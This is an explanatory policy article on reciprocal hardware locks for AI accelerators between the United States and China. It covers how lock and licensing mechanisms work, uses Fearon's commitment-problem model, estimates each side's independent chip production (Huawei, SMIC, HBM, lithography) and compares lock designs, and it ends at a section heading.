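# Reciprocal AI chip locks when the rival builds chips on an independent supply chain

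## What a reciprocal chip lock is and why the rival's factories matter

A reciprocal chip lock is a proposed arms-control measure for artificial intelligence. Two states each fit their AI accelerators, the data-center chips that train and run AI models, with hardware that lets the other state check the chips or deny them permission to run. The idea comes from compute governance, a field that starts from the observation that computing power is easier to trace and count than the other inputs to AI.

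The United States might offer China a trade. Every new Nvidia accelerator in an American data center would carry a lock that lets the chip keep running only with both American and Chinese signatures, and China would do the same with Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Here the United States is the leader, meaning the state with more AI computing capacity, and China is the rival. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the leader's chips with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. China makes, or is trying to make, its Ascend chips in factories that the United States neither supplies nor sees into. Could the leader accept this trade?

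No state is known to have locked its own chips for a rival's benefit. There are research proposals, and the most detailed is a three-part series commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call the international use of such hardware quite novel. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

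American policy debate has mostly been about using the same hardware to keep US control over chips sold abroad. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, recommends mechanisms on exported chips to make them harder to smuggle into China. A reciprocal lock would instead give another government some control over the chips that the United States keeps.

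### The parts of a lock

The guarantee processor is a small security chip that sits between the accelerator and the rest of the data center, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list what it needs:

- a reliable clock, because permissions expire
- a secure source of random numbers, and the means to make and check cryptographic signatures
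- trustworthy measurements of what the accelerator is doing
- an update process that works only with the right authorizations.

It can be much simpler than the accelerator, so its maker could publish the whole design and let a foreign state inspect it without giving away trade secrets.

The secure enclosure surrounds both chips. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one wipes the secret keys when it detects tampering and, in the harsher versions, blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough where the lock only has to prove what a chip did in the past. Guarantees about the future need a tamper-responsive enclosure, since an owner who no longer minds getting caught can open a tamper-evident one. The closest existing products protect small cryptographic processors, which give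 off far less heat than an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the top rating under the American FIPS 140 standard and are unsure whether any would withstand an attack by a state.

Each pair of keys consists of a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which can only check them. Each guarantee processor signs statements about its accelerator with its own private key. Each state keeps its private key at home, and the factory installs both states' public keys during assembly. When China "partly holds the keys" to an American chip, it has one of the private keys whose signature that chip requires.

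The states sign the operating license, a message that permits one particular device to run until a given date. CNAS describes a variant that replaces the date with a meter, so the chip uses up its license as it performs operations.

Much of this is familiar from consumer electronics. iPhones contain a security module that keeps unauthorized software off the device, and some chip firms already sell licenses that let them switch features off remotely. But CNAS also warns that the makers of commercial mechanisms seldom design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Under a reciprocal lock, that attacker would be the government of the country where the chip is located.

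### One chip and its license

Take a single accelerator in a data center in Virginia, on a three-month license. The details are illustrative, though three months is the interval that Petrie and colleagues suggest for compulsory firmware updates. An ordinary renewal could go like this:

1. Some weeks before the license runs out, the guarantee processor produces a signed statement. It contains the device's identity, its firmware version and whatever the agreement requires about use, for example that the chip took part in no training run above an agreed size.
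2. The operator sends the statement to an office in Washington and another in Beijing. Each office compares it with a register of chips and, if satisfied, signs a license with a new expiry date.
3. The operator loads the license. The guarantee processor checks both signatures against its stored public keys and moves the expiry date forward. The accelerator never stops working.

If Beijing declines to sign a new license, the chip keeps working until its onboard clock reaches the old license's expiry date. The guarantee processor then blocks the accelerator. In a milder design, it instead applies baseline rules, under which the chip may still work in a small cluster or run models that both governments have approved in advance.

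A direct "stop" command would be unreliable because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block the command. The owner cannot forge the signature needed to renew a license, so refusing to renew is the only dependable way to turn the chips off, but it is slow. With three-month licenses and evenly spread renewals, about half of the chips would still be running six weeks after the refusal. One-week licenses would work much faster, but Beijing could then shut down every American data center within a week at any time.

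The lock's effect also depends on how many signatures the chip needs. If either government's signature is enough, Washington can keep licensing its own chips, and the Chinese key gives China no control over them. Each country has control over the other's chips only if both signatures are required.

### Three kinds of lock

A license that a foreign government can refuse is the most intrusive option. Petrie and colleagues also describe locks that only prove how a chip was used, and locks that enforce fixed rules.

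In a lock of the proving kind, each guarantee processor attaches a signed record to its share of a computation, with the number of arithmetic operations that went into it. Other processors add up the records, and the data center can then release just a single claim, such as that a model took less than the agreed amount of computing to train. The claim need not reveal the exact amount or anything else about the model. Nothing in the hardware prevents a violation, and the owner can stop reporting at any time. The penalty has to come from outside the chip, and in practice it would probably be that the other side stops complying too.

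With fixed rules, the guarantee processor itself blocks violations, for instance by halting a training run at a computing ceiling. If any change to the rules needs both states' signatures, neither can drop them alone. A softer version is a binding commitment, a rule that an owner accepts for a set period and cannot revoke early. Such rules only work for things that can be detected in the computation. For example, a model that searches for software flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

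The switch-off lock lets a government react to events that no chip can detect, such as a breach of another part of the agreement or a missing batch of accelerators. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the series, treats a pair of such locks as a mutual veto. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. Its value would lie in bargaining, where a state that had fallen behind could press the leader to slow down or share technology.

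Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on proof would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, so a stronger lock is not necessarily better for stability. If one side secretly finds a way around enforced rules, the other side's chips stay restricted until it can unlock them, and the cheater pulls ahead in the meantime. If the locks only report, the other side can respond the day it finds out. This argument comes from a simple model and nobody has tested it, but it is a serious objection to the assumption that a state should want the tightest lock available.

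### What the lock is supposed to replace

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which neither side can be sure that the other is keeping its word. Better information about what the other side is doing would help.

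It does much less for the commitment problem, which can arise even between states that understand each other perfectly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war destroys things both would rather keep. Part of his answer concerns shifts in power, which he models with two states, A and B, that divide something worth 1 in every period. A makes a demand, and B accepts it or goes to war. A would win a war in the first period with probability p₁, and a war in any later period with a higher probability p₂. The winner takes everything from then on. War costs B an amount c, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before.

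Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B can bear, which comes to p₂ + c(1 − δ) per period. A cannot credibly promise to ask for less. So B attacks now, even if A offers it the whole of the first period, whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

As an illustration with invented numbers, let p₁ be 0.4, c be 1 and δ be 0.9. Fighting today is then worth 5 to B. If A's chance of winning is about to jump to 0.8, accepting is worth at most 1.9, so B fights. If the chance will rise only to 0.45, accepting is worth 5.05, so B narrowly prefers peace. The war in the first case is wasteful. Fighting hurts A too, so both states would do better by dividing things permanently at today's odds, 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, but A cannot commit to that.

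As Fearon puts it, the declining state does not fight because it expects an attack later. It fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growth in this way, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. (Fearon doubts that this logic produced the war by itself. He thinks it made Berlin readier to run the risk.)

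If AI widens the American lead, the United States is the rising state and China the one in relative decline, a reversal of their usual roles. Washington might sincerely promise not to use a decisive advantage to coerce China, but Beijing would have no reason to trust a later and much stronger American government to keep that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies the argument to a state close to building superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

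Fearon does allow that a rising state can make itself safer by limiting the sources of its new strength or transferring some of them to the other side. A lock on the leader's accelerators would be such a limit. As long as American chips could not run without Beijing's signature, Beijing would not need to believe anything about future American intentions. A lock that only proves past use would not remove that need, although it would let Beijing notice a change of course sooner.

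In the same article, Fearon cautions that the things states bargain over can themselves be sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A key to American data centers is a similar concession, because whoever holds it can use it to demand more later. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism underlies both this problem and preventive war. According to Fearon, the bargain fails only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in one side's strength. That favors small steps, which locks allow. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns binding a fraction of their chips.

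### One supply chain or two

All of this applies only to chips that carry a lock. If both states had to buy every accelerator from the same factories, inspectors from each could stand on the assembly line, watch the guarantee processors being installed and record the serial numbers. Aarne and Petrie also propose thorough testing of a random sample, perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance that this check, one of several, would catch at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Apart from chips sold before the agreement, the inspectors would have counted nearly every chip in existence. A state that left the agreement would have nowhere to buy replacements without locks.

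When each side has an independent supply chain, China fits the locks to its Ascend chips and the United States fits them to its own, so each has to worry about whether the other's locks are genuine. Inspectors who sample the production lines their hosts have declared might pick up a doctored chip, but they can't pick up chips made on an undeclared line this way.

Either state can also leave openly by making chips without locks again. Suppose the rival has a million locked accelerators and factories that make 50,000 a month (round numbers for illustration, not estimates). It announces its exit, and the leader stops signing for the rival's chips. If the locks hold, the million chips stop working within three months. By then the rival has built 150,000 unlocked chips, which run without the leader's signature. It needs 20 months from its exit to get back to a million, though a hidden stockpile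 or larger factories would shorten that. The rival also stops signing for the leader's locked chips, so those stop working too. The advantage then goes to whichever side can build unlocked accelerators faster or remove the locks from its old ones sooner.

A lock between two chip-making states can delay either one's exit, and the length of the delay depends on the factories. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state with its own production could leave gradually, and they count this as a benefit because it gives the others a chance to react. They also noted in April 2025 that no single state, including the United States, had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. But in a reciprocal lock, a state only needs to be able to make accelerators without the other side's consent, even if it can't make everything at home. The leader can do that for as long as Taiwan and the Netherlands cooperate.

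Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might deliberately spread out chip production so that no state or bloc could make accelerators alone. Current incentives discourage this. CNAS warned in 2024 that blanket American export controls encourage foreign firms to remove American companies from their supply chains, which weakens the leverage a shared chain would give.

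## Measuring what each side can build without the other

Neither the United States nor China could make as many accelerators on its own as it does today, so estimates based on current output might understate how long either would need to escape a reciprocal lock. American chips depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Chinese chips depend on foreign chipmaking machines and, in 2026, still partly on foreign memory.

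An accelerator goes through six steps, and on the leader's side allies carry out most of them:

- Engineers lay out the chip with design software, mainly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens EDA.
- Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells those.
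- A factory, or fab, turns the wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. For most American designs this happens at TSMC in Taiwan.
- Memory makers stack memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American.
- A packaging line mounts the logic and the memory side by side. Virtually all American AI chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS.
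- Manufacturers wire the finished chips into servers and racks. This is probably the easiest step to move to another country.

### What the leader needs from its allies

Some advanced chip production now takes place in the United States, but it is hard to say how much. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, put the vast majority of production in Taiwan and noted that TSMC had also begun making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona. It gave no percentage for Arizona or for packaging outside Taiwan. Anyone negotiating a lock would have to get both figures from TSMC, because a die made in Arizona is not an accelerator until it has been packaged with memory.

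Fitting the lock would need Taiwan's consent. If TSMC installs the guarantee processors and the two states' public keys, the Taiwanese government has to let it put Beijing's key into American chips, and probably has to admit Chinese inspectors to the production line. Taiwan would find this hard to accept because Beijing claims the island as its own. Washington could instead have the locks fitted in the United States, but the chips would then leave Taiwan unlocked, and Beijing would still want to count them at the factory gate.

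Other allies are involved as buyers. The Institute for Progress assumes that partner countries get about a quarter of the American-designed chips that do not go to China. In 2026 that would be about 1.7 million B300-equivalents (chips counted by their computing power relative to Nvidia's B300), several times Huawei's output. American firms could rent those chips remotely, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept a lock that left the chips out. The governments hosting them would therefore have to accept Chinese keys too.

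Washington can press its allies. It claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and in 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, a policy that has held. But Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Dutch and Japanese suppliers were still selling China tools, components and servicing. If allies still don't fully agree on what to withhold from China after seven years, they may take at least as long to agree to give it a key.

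Losing Taiwan would do more damage than losing ASML. Without Dutch help, ASML's machines would keep running for a while, though they would need parts and engineers. Expansion would stop for many years because no other company makes EUV machines. A blockade of Taiwan would stop most of America's new accelerators at once, and a new fab takes years to build and equip. If this happened while a reciprocal lock was in force, American data centers would still need Beijing's signature every three months, and Washington could no longer order unlocked chips to replace the locked ones. China could impose the blockade itself, so a large American lead in production offers less protection against a Chinese refusal to sign than it appears to.

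### How far China gets without EUV

China, by contrast, has most of its factories at home, but much of what they use is foreign. Chinese chip designers still rely on design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, although Beijing backs domestic alternatives such as Empyrean and Primarius. Losing access to this software would mainly hurt future designs, because a fab can keep making a chip whose design is finished.

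The logic dies come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR on a process called N+3. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have a longer wavelength than EUV, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. This slows production and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI, a research institute that published a study of Huawei's output in 2026, puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip reaches about 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20 percent denser than N+3, and Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to produce anything denser than a 5-nanometer equivalent this decade.

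Yield, the share of dies that work, is a bigger problem than density. The Institute for Progress cited reports of 5 to 20 percent for Ascend chips in 2025, against a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell. Huawei has responded by making the dies smaller. In the simplest model, a die of area A works with probability

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a smartphone die of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70 percent, which makes D about 0.0026 per square millimeter. At that defect rate, a die of 665 square millimeters, roughly the size in the older Ascend 910C, would work 18 percent of the time. One of 400 square millimeters, as in the Ascend 950, would work 35 percent of the time. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many good ones. Real yields should be somewhat better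 than this, because designers build in spare circuits and can sell a chip with part of it switched off.

According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC also aims to raise its 7- and 5-nanometer capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of about 20,000. Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs, and the House Select Committee cites a Reuters report that another firm, Huali, is preparing a 7-nanometer line in Shanghai. These are all plans. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that SMIC's existing capacity is almost fully used and that its quarterly revenue reached a record $3.19 billion. SMIC's co-chief executive expects the industry's shortage to last until at least mid-2028.

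JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to make from the start of the wafer, compared with three months for similar TSMC processes. If China left a lock agreement and ordered its fabs to speed up, the extra wafers would not become accelerators for most of a year. It could add accelerators sooner only if it already had half-finished wafers or spare dies in storage.

### Memory is the tightest limit

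SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, was already calling HBM the bottleneck in Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI has since built its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output around memory. It works out how many chips each source of memory could support, and arrives at 1.5 million:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with a cheaper, slower kind of memory, which the Chinese firm CXMT could supply
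- 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs, with Korean HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the American ban of December 2024 or smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC
- 80,000 more 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM.

Only the chips with Chinese memory are good evidence of what China can build alone, and there are 990,000 of them. By Epoch AI's measure, each Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so these chips provide 500,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents in Huawei's 2026 output. The rest, more than two-fifths, depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year.

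Even the 500,000 is uncertain. Epoch AI infers the 950PR's memory from its specifications and a purported photograph of the chip, and Huawei has published few production details. The House Select Committee is much more pessimistic, holding that CXMT has not reached mass production of HBM and that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. In 2025 the Institute for Progress pointed out that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. TSMC had made nearly three million of those dies for the Chinese firm Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei. The 950's launch, its customers' large orders and SMIC's full order books strongly suggest that Chinese production is no longer negligible, but they don't show how large it is.

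Analysts also disagree about how far behind Chinese memory is. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts CXMT one generation behind the Korean leaders, with the next generation planned for 2027. Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Production volume probably matters more than the size of this gap. In SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI, CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei would have to share that supply with rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

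### How independent the Chinese chain really is

A factory that the leader no longer supplies may still be full of machines the leader supplied earlier. The House Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the major foreign toolmakers, including Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. China's share of ASML's DUV machine sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

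These machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so a foreign boycott of servicing would hurt, but probably slowly. The Committee cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs were already upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and outside engineers, well enough to keep 7-nanometer production going. Nobody outside China seems to know how long a fab could run this way. In June Feith urged the Senate to pass the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict key tools for all of China and make it a violation to service controlled tools in advanced Chinese fabs.

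China is replacing some foreign chipmaking tools faster than others. Overall, Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market for wafer-making equipment to rise from 28 percent in 2026 to 52 percent in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies would make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor chain by 2028. The two percentages measure different things, but both would leave a large share to foreign suppliers in 2028.

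How many advanced chips China can make on its own depends largely on lithography. In July 2026, it began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the type that SMIC needs for its advanced chips (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). The target is about five machines a year, against ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Producing the machines also doesn't mean that they can already be used to make 7-nanometer chips. ASML sold its first commercial immersion machines in 2003, and TSMC began 7-nanometer production in 2018. China should be able to take less than fifteen years, since it knows the technology can work and has foreign machines to study, but fully replacing those machines by 2028 looks very unlikely.

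EUV is further off. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV machine but gave no date. James describes an existing prototype that has made no chips. The newest hardware is a light source from a startup, Langdao Silex, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and expects to need three to five years to commercialize it. It showed the device switched off, and it appears to measure the power where the light originates, before the losses on the way into the machine. ASML's supplier Cymer delivered up to 11 watts during wafer exposure in 2012, and ASML was using 250-watt sources in mass production by 2018. If China also took six years, its source would be ready around 2032,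 and it would still need the rest of the machine, including mirrors and a wafer stage. Jo (2026) reached a similar conclusion later in October in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and Epoch AI expects no usable Chinese EUV before 2030.

China is strongest in the last two steps. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for customers worldwide for decades. Their newer methods rely on European bonding machines, which American export controls mostly don't cover, and the Chinese firm Naura unveiled its own in March 2026. Huawei designs its own servers and networks, and its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's rack.

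China could leave an agreement and keep making accelerators for months, perhaps a few years, with the machines it already has, but it could not expand as planned without foreign tools. The leader is more vulnerable in the short run, when a crisis in Taiwan would hit hardest, but has much better prospects over a decade because the firms that know how to build advanced fabs are on its side. A reciprocal lock with three-month licenses operates on the short timescale, where China's position is better than one would expect from its technology.

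### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, announced in September 2026 that the company's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Each generation has two variants, PR and DT. The PR chips handle the first stage of running a model, when it processes the user's input. The DT chips have faster memory and suit both training and the later stage, when the model writes its answer.

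Huawei says that each generation of its chips will roughly double the computing power of the last. The table uses that claimed rate without adjustment, starting from 2 petaFLOPS for the Ascend 950 (two quadrillion operations a second with four-bit numbers). An Nvidia B300 reaches 13.5 petaFLOPS.

| Chip | Planned launch | PetaFLOPS (four-bit) | Fraction of a B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 2026 | 2 | 0.15 |
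| Ascend 960DT and 960PR | first and third quarters of 2027 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8 | 0.59 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 16 | 1.19 |

On this schedule Huawei passes the B300 in 2029. Nvidia will have newer chips by then, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by next year. Huawei's doublings must also come mostly from larger packages with more silicon in them, because SMIC's process barely improves between the 950 and the 970. Each chip will therefore use more of a wafer, and the same factory will make fewer chips.

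After that, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic so that an older process can match the density of a newer one. Its latest phone chips already use it, and an executive says tests of the 2027 version beat expectations, according to Al Bayan's *هواوي تتجاوز القيود الأمريكية بتقنية جديدة للرقائق*. Accelerators are harder to stack because they are large and run hot. At the defect rate from the phone example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with about 1 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimeter dies. Epoch AI puts the first Ascend accelerator with LogicFolding, the 990, in 2030.

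Setting a launch date does not mean Huawei can make the chip in large numbers. Wang did not explain how Huawei would get around its manufacturing bottlenecks, and the company recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing scarce components. DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips into one data center in Inner Mongolia, which is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

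### Counting both sides in one unit

Huawei reportedly wants to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. To compare this with American output, multiply by the chip's performance relative to a B300:

750,000 × 2 / 13.5 ≈ 111,000 B300-equivalents

The result depends somewhat on the ratings. With eight-bit numbers, a 950 reaches 1 petaFLOPS and an H100 reaches 1.979, so the same 750,000 chips equal 379,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress equates 6.89 million B300s with 26.1 million H100s, or 3.79 H100s per B300, so the 750,000 chips equal 100,000 B300s. This differs from the earlier result because the institute's rating for the B300 is equivalent to 15 petaFLOPS instead of 13.5.

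The chips' intended use makes a much bigger difference. When a model generates an answer, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. A 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and a B300 moves 8, so by that measure the Huawei chip counts as half a B300 instead of a seventh. Software problems lower the Huawei chips' value for training. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, and they still could not finish a training run, although DeepSeek's later V4 model runs well on those chips. An agreement that limited only training would therefore need a different exchange rate from one that limited all use.

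With the Institute's rate of 3.79, the main estimates for 2026 look like this:

| Source of the estimate | Huawei's 2026 output | In B300-equivalents | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, via Institute for Progress | Ascend 910B and 910C | 62,000 | model of manufacturing capacity |
| Bloomberg, via Institute for Progress | Ascend 910B and 910C | 160,000 | press forecast |
| Huawei's target, via Tom's Hardware | 750,000 Ascend 950PRs only | 100,000 | company plan |
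| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips of all types | 232,000 | memory supply, source by source |

The Institute for Progress published its range of 62,000 to 160,000 in October 2025, before the Ascend 950 went into production. SemiAnalysis supplied the low end and expected output to fall as the stockpiles ran down. The Institute compared this range with its projection of 6.89 million B300-equivalents of American-designed chips. To get that figure, it estimated the number of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025, assumed the total would grow 2.3 times in a year, took the increase as Nvidia's production, and divided by 0.63, Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Both figures were eight months old when Feith quoted them to the Senate in June 2026.

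Epoch AI's newer count for Huawei is above that range, but its count for Nvidia is also higher, at 23 million H100-equivalents for 2026, compared with about 16 million by the Institute's method. If Nvidia still has 63 percent of the packaging, all American designs would total 36.5 million, and Huawei's 880,000 would be 2.4 percent of that. The Institute's figure was 1 to 2 percent, so the two sources differ less on the ratio than on either count.

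Independent analysts haven't measured Huawei's production directly, and their estimates can be far off. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI later put the figure at 800,000. Part of the gap may come from dies and memory that Huawei had stockpiled, which a count of Chinese factory capacity would not include.

Most of these sources also have a position to defend. The Institute for Progress and Feith want tighter export controls, and their case is stronger if existing controls have left China's chip industry far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) also supports that case, though it uses generous numbers for Huawei to avoid the criticism that it underestimates the company. According to TrendForce's summary of the calculation, Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's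 computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even with two million chips the first year and four million the second. Epoch AI also attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls, but it has published its model and inputs, so skeptics can change them.

Huawei has customers to win and says much less about quantities. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China but gives no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. This shows little about Huawei's volume, because Nvidia's chief executive puts his company's share there at zero. Xu also concedes that Huawei's individual chips are weaker and that it cannot meet demand at home. Huawei's revenue forecast is more informative. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, which would be $8,000 per chip if it sold 1.5 million. Epoch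 AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT. Either the cheaper models sell for very little, or Huawei is delivering fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, or the forecast is out of date.

Annual production is also only part of the computing power China can use. A newer Institute for Progress study, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* in October 2026, adds up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents now and 8.8 million in 2027. About 65 percent of the 2027 total is on American-designed chips, so a lock fitted only to Chinese-made accelerators would cover about a third of the computing power available to China that year.

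### What would change the picture by 2028

Chinese memory production is the main variable to watch. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only domestic HBM, will make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. This forecast already includes CXMT's twentyfold expansion. The American advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold, but Nvidia's better chips offset most of China's gain. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's share rises from 1.4 percent in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Huawei's output could grow much faster after that. Epoch AI roughly calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if China's memory industry grows as quickly as its boosters hope.

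Huawei could beat the 2028 forecast by putting slower memory into more of its chips, as it did with the 950PR, or by smuggling on an enormous scale. In one case Epoch AI considers, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, and reaches 11 percent of Nvidia's output. A ban on servicing foreign tools would lower Huawei's output, though the effect would shrink each year if Chinese toolmakers grow as Bernstein expects.

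The most useful change for the United States would be to make more chips outside Taiwan. Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 232,000 B300-equivalents is only about 3.4 percent of the Institute's American total. If TSMC made that share of American-designed chips in Arizona, and a company could package them there with Korean or American memory, the United States could match Huawei's output during a blockade. Replacing a large stock of locked chips quickly would take far more production.

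## Choosing a lock that both sides could trust on rival-made chips

If Huawei makes the Ascend and also fits its lock, the United States has to rely on a lock made by the country that the lock is meant to restrain. Chinese engineers could leave a weakness in every lock, or fit good locks to most chips and dummies to the rest. If an American firm made and fitted the locks instead, China would have to run its data centers on parts that might contain a hidden off switch, something Beijing already suspects American chips of having.

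Washington needs to know that China can't get around the lock on an Ascend chip, and Beijing needs to know that the lock does only what the agreement allows. On Nvidia's chips, these needs are reversed. Aarne and Petrie discuss four ways to build a lock under these conditions, and most of them help one government more than the other.

### Adapting an existing chip or designing a new one

The quickest option is to adapt existing hardware. Accelerators often contain small processors, and many devices load only firmware signed by the manufacturer. A firmware update could make such a chip require a license every few months. But Huawei makes the Ascend, so if Beijing wanted to leave the agreement, Huawei could sign a version without the license check and the chips would accept it. Nvidia could do the same for Washington. The two governments could require that every update also carry both of their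 signatures, but each would still have to trust that the other's chipmaker had left no other way to bypass the lock.

Aarne and Petrie also doubt commercial security parts because manufacturers tie them closely to proprietary products and rush them to market, which leaves less time for security testing. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can read, would be a better start. But reading a design may not be enough, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards.

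Even if the design is sound, the factory may have built something different. To check, Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design. They also suggest using FPGAs, chips with a regular grid of circuits that the user configures after manufacture. The grid makes unwanted additions easier to spot, and the factory can't be sure which part of it will do the sensitive work.

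A suspicious state may accept only a new design that both sides develop together. Engineers would have to justify each choice to their counterparts, which would make it hard to slip in a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie think joint development matters most for the enclosure. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a processor's logic is correct, but there is no such proof for an enclosure.

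The engineering looks cheap. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years to design an open guarantee processor and 2 to 10 to adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to data centers. They put an entire development program at $10 million to $100 million. Those estimates are for a team that wants to cooperate, and two rival governments arguing over every component would need longer. Makers of tamper protection also commonly keep their methods secret, so in a joint design the United States would have to teach China some of its best techniques or leave them out.

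A Chinese factory would install the jointly designed lock in the Ascend as a standard part. Joint design protects both states against flaws in the plans, but Washington would still have to check the finished parts.

### Two processors from opposing blocs

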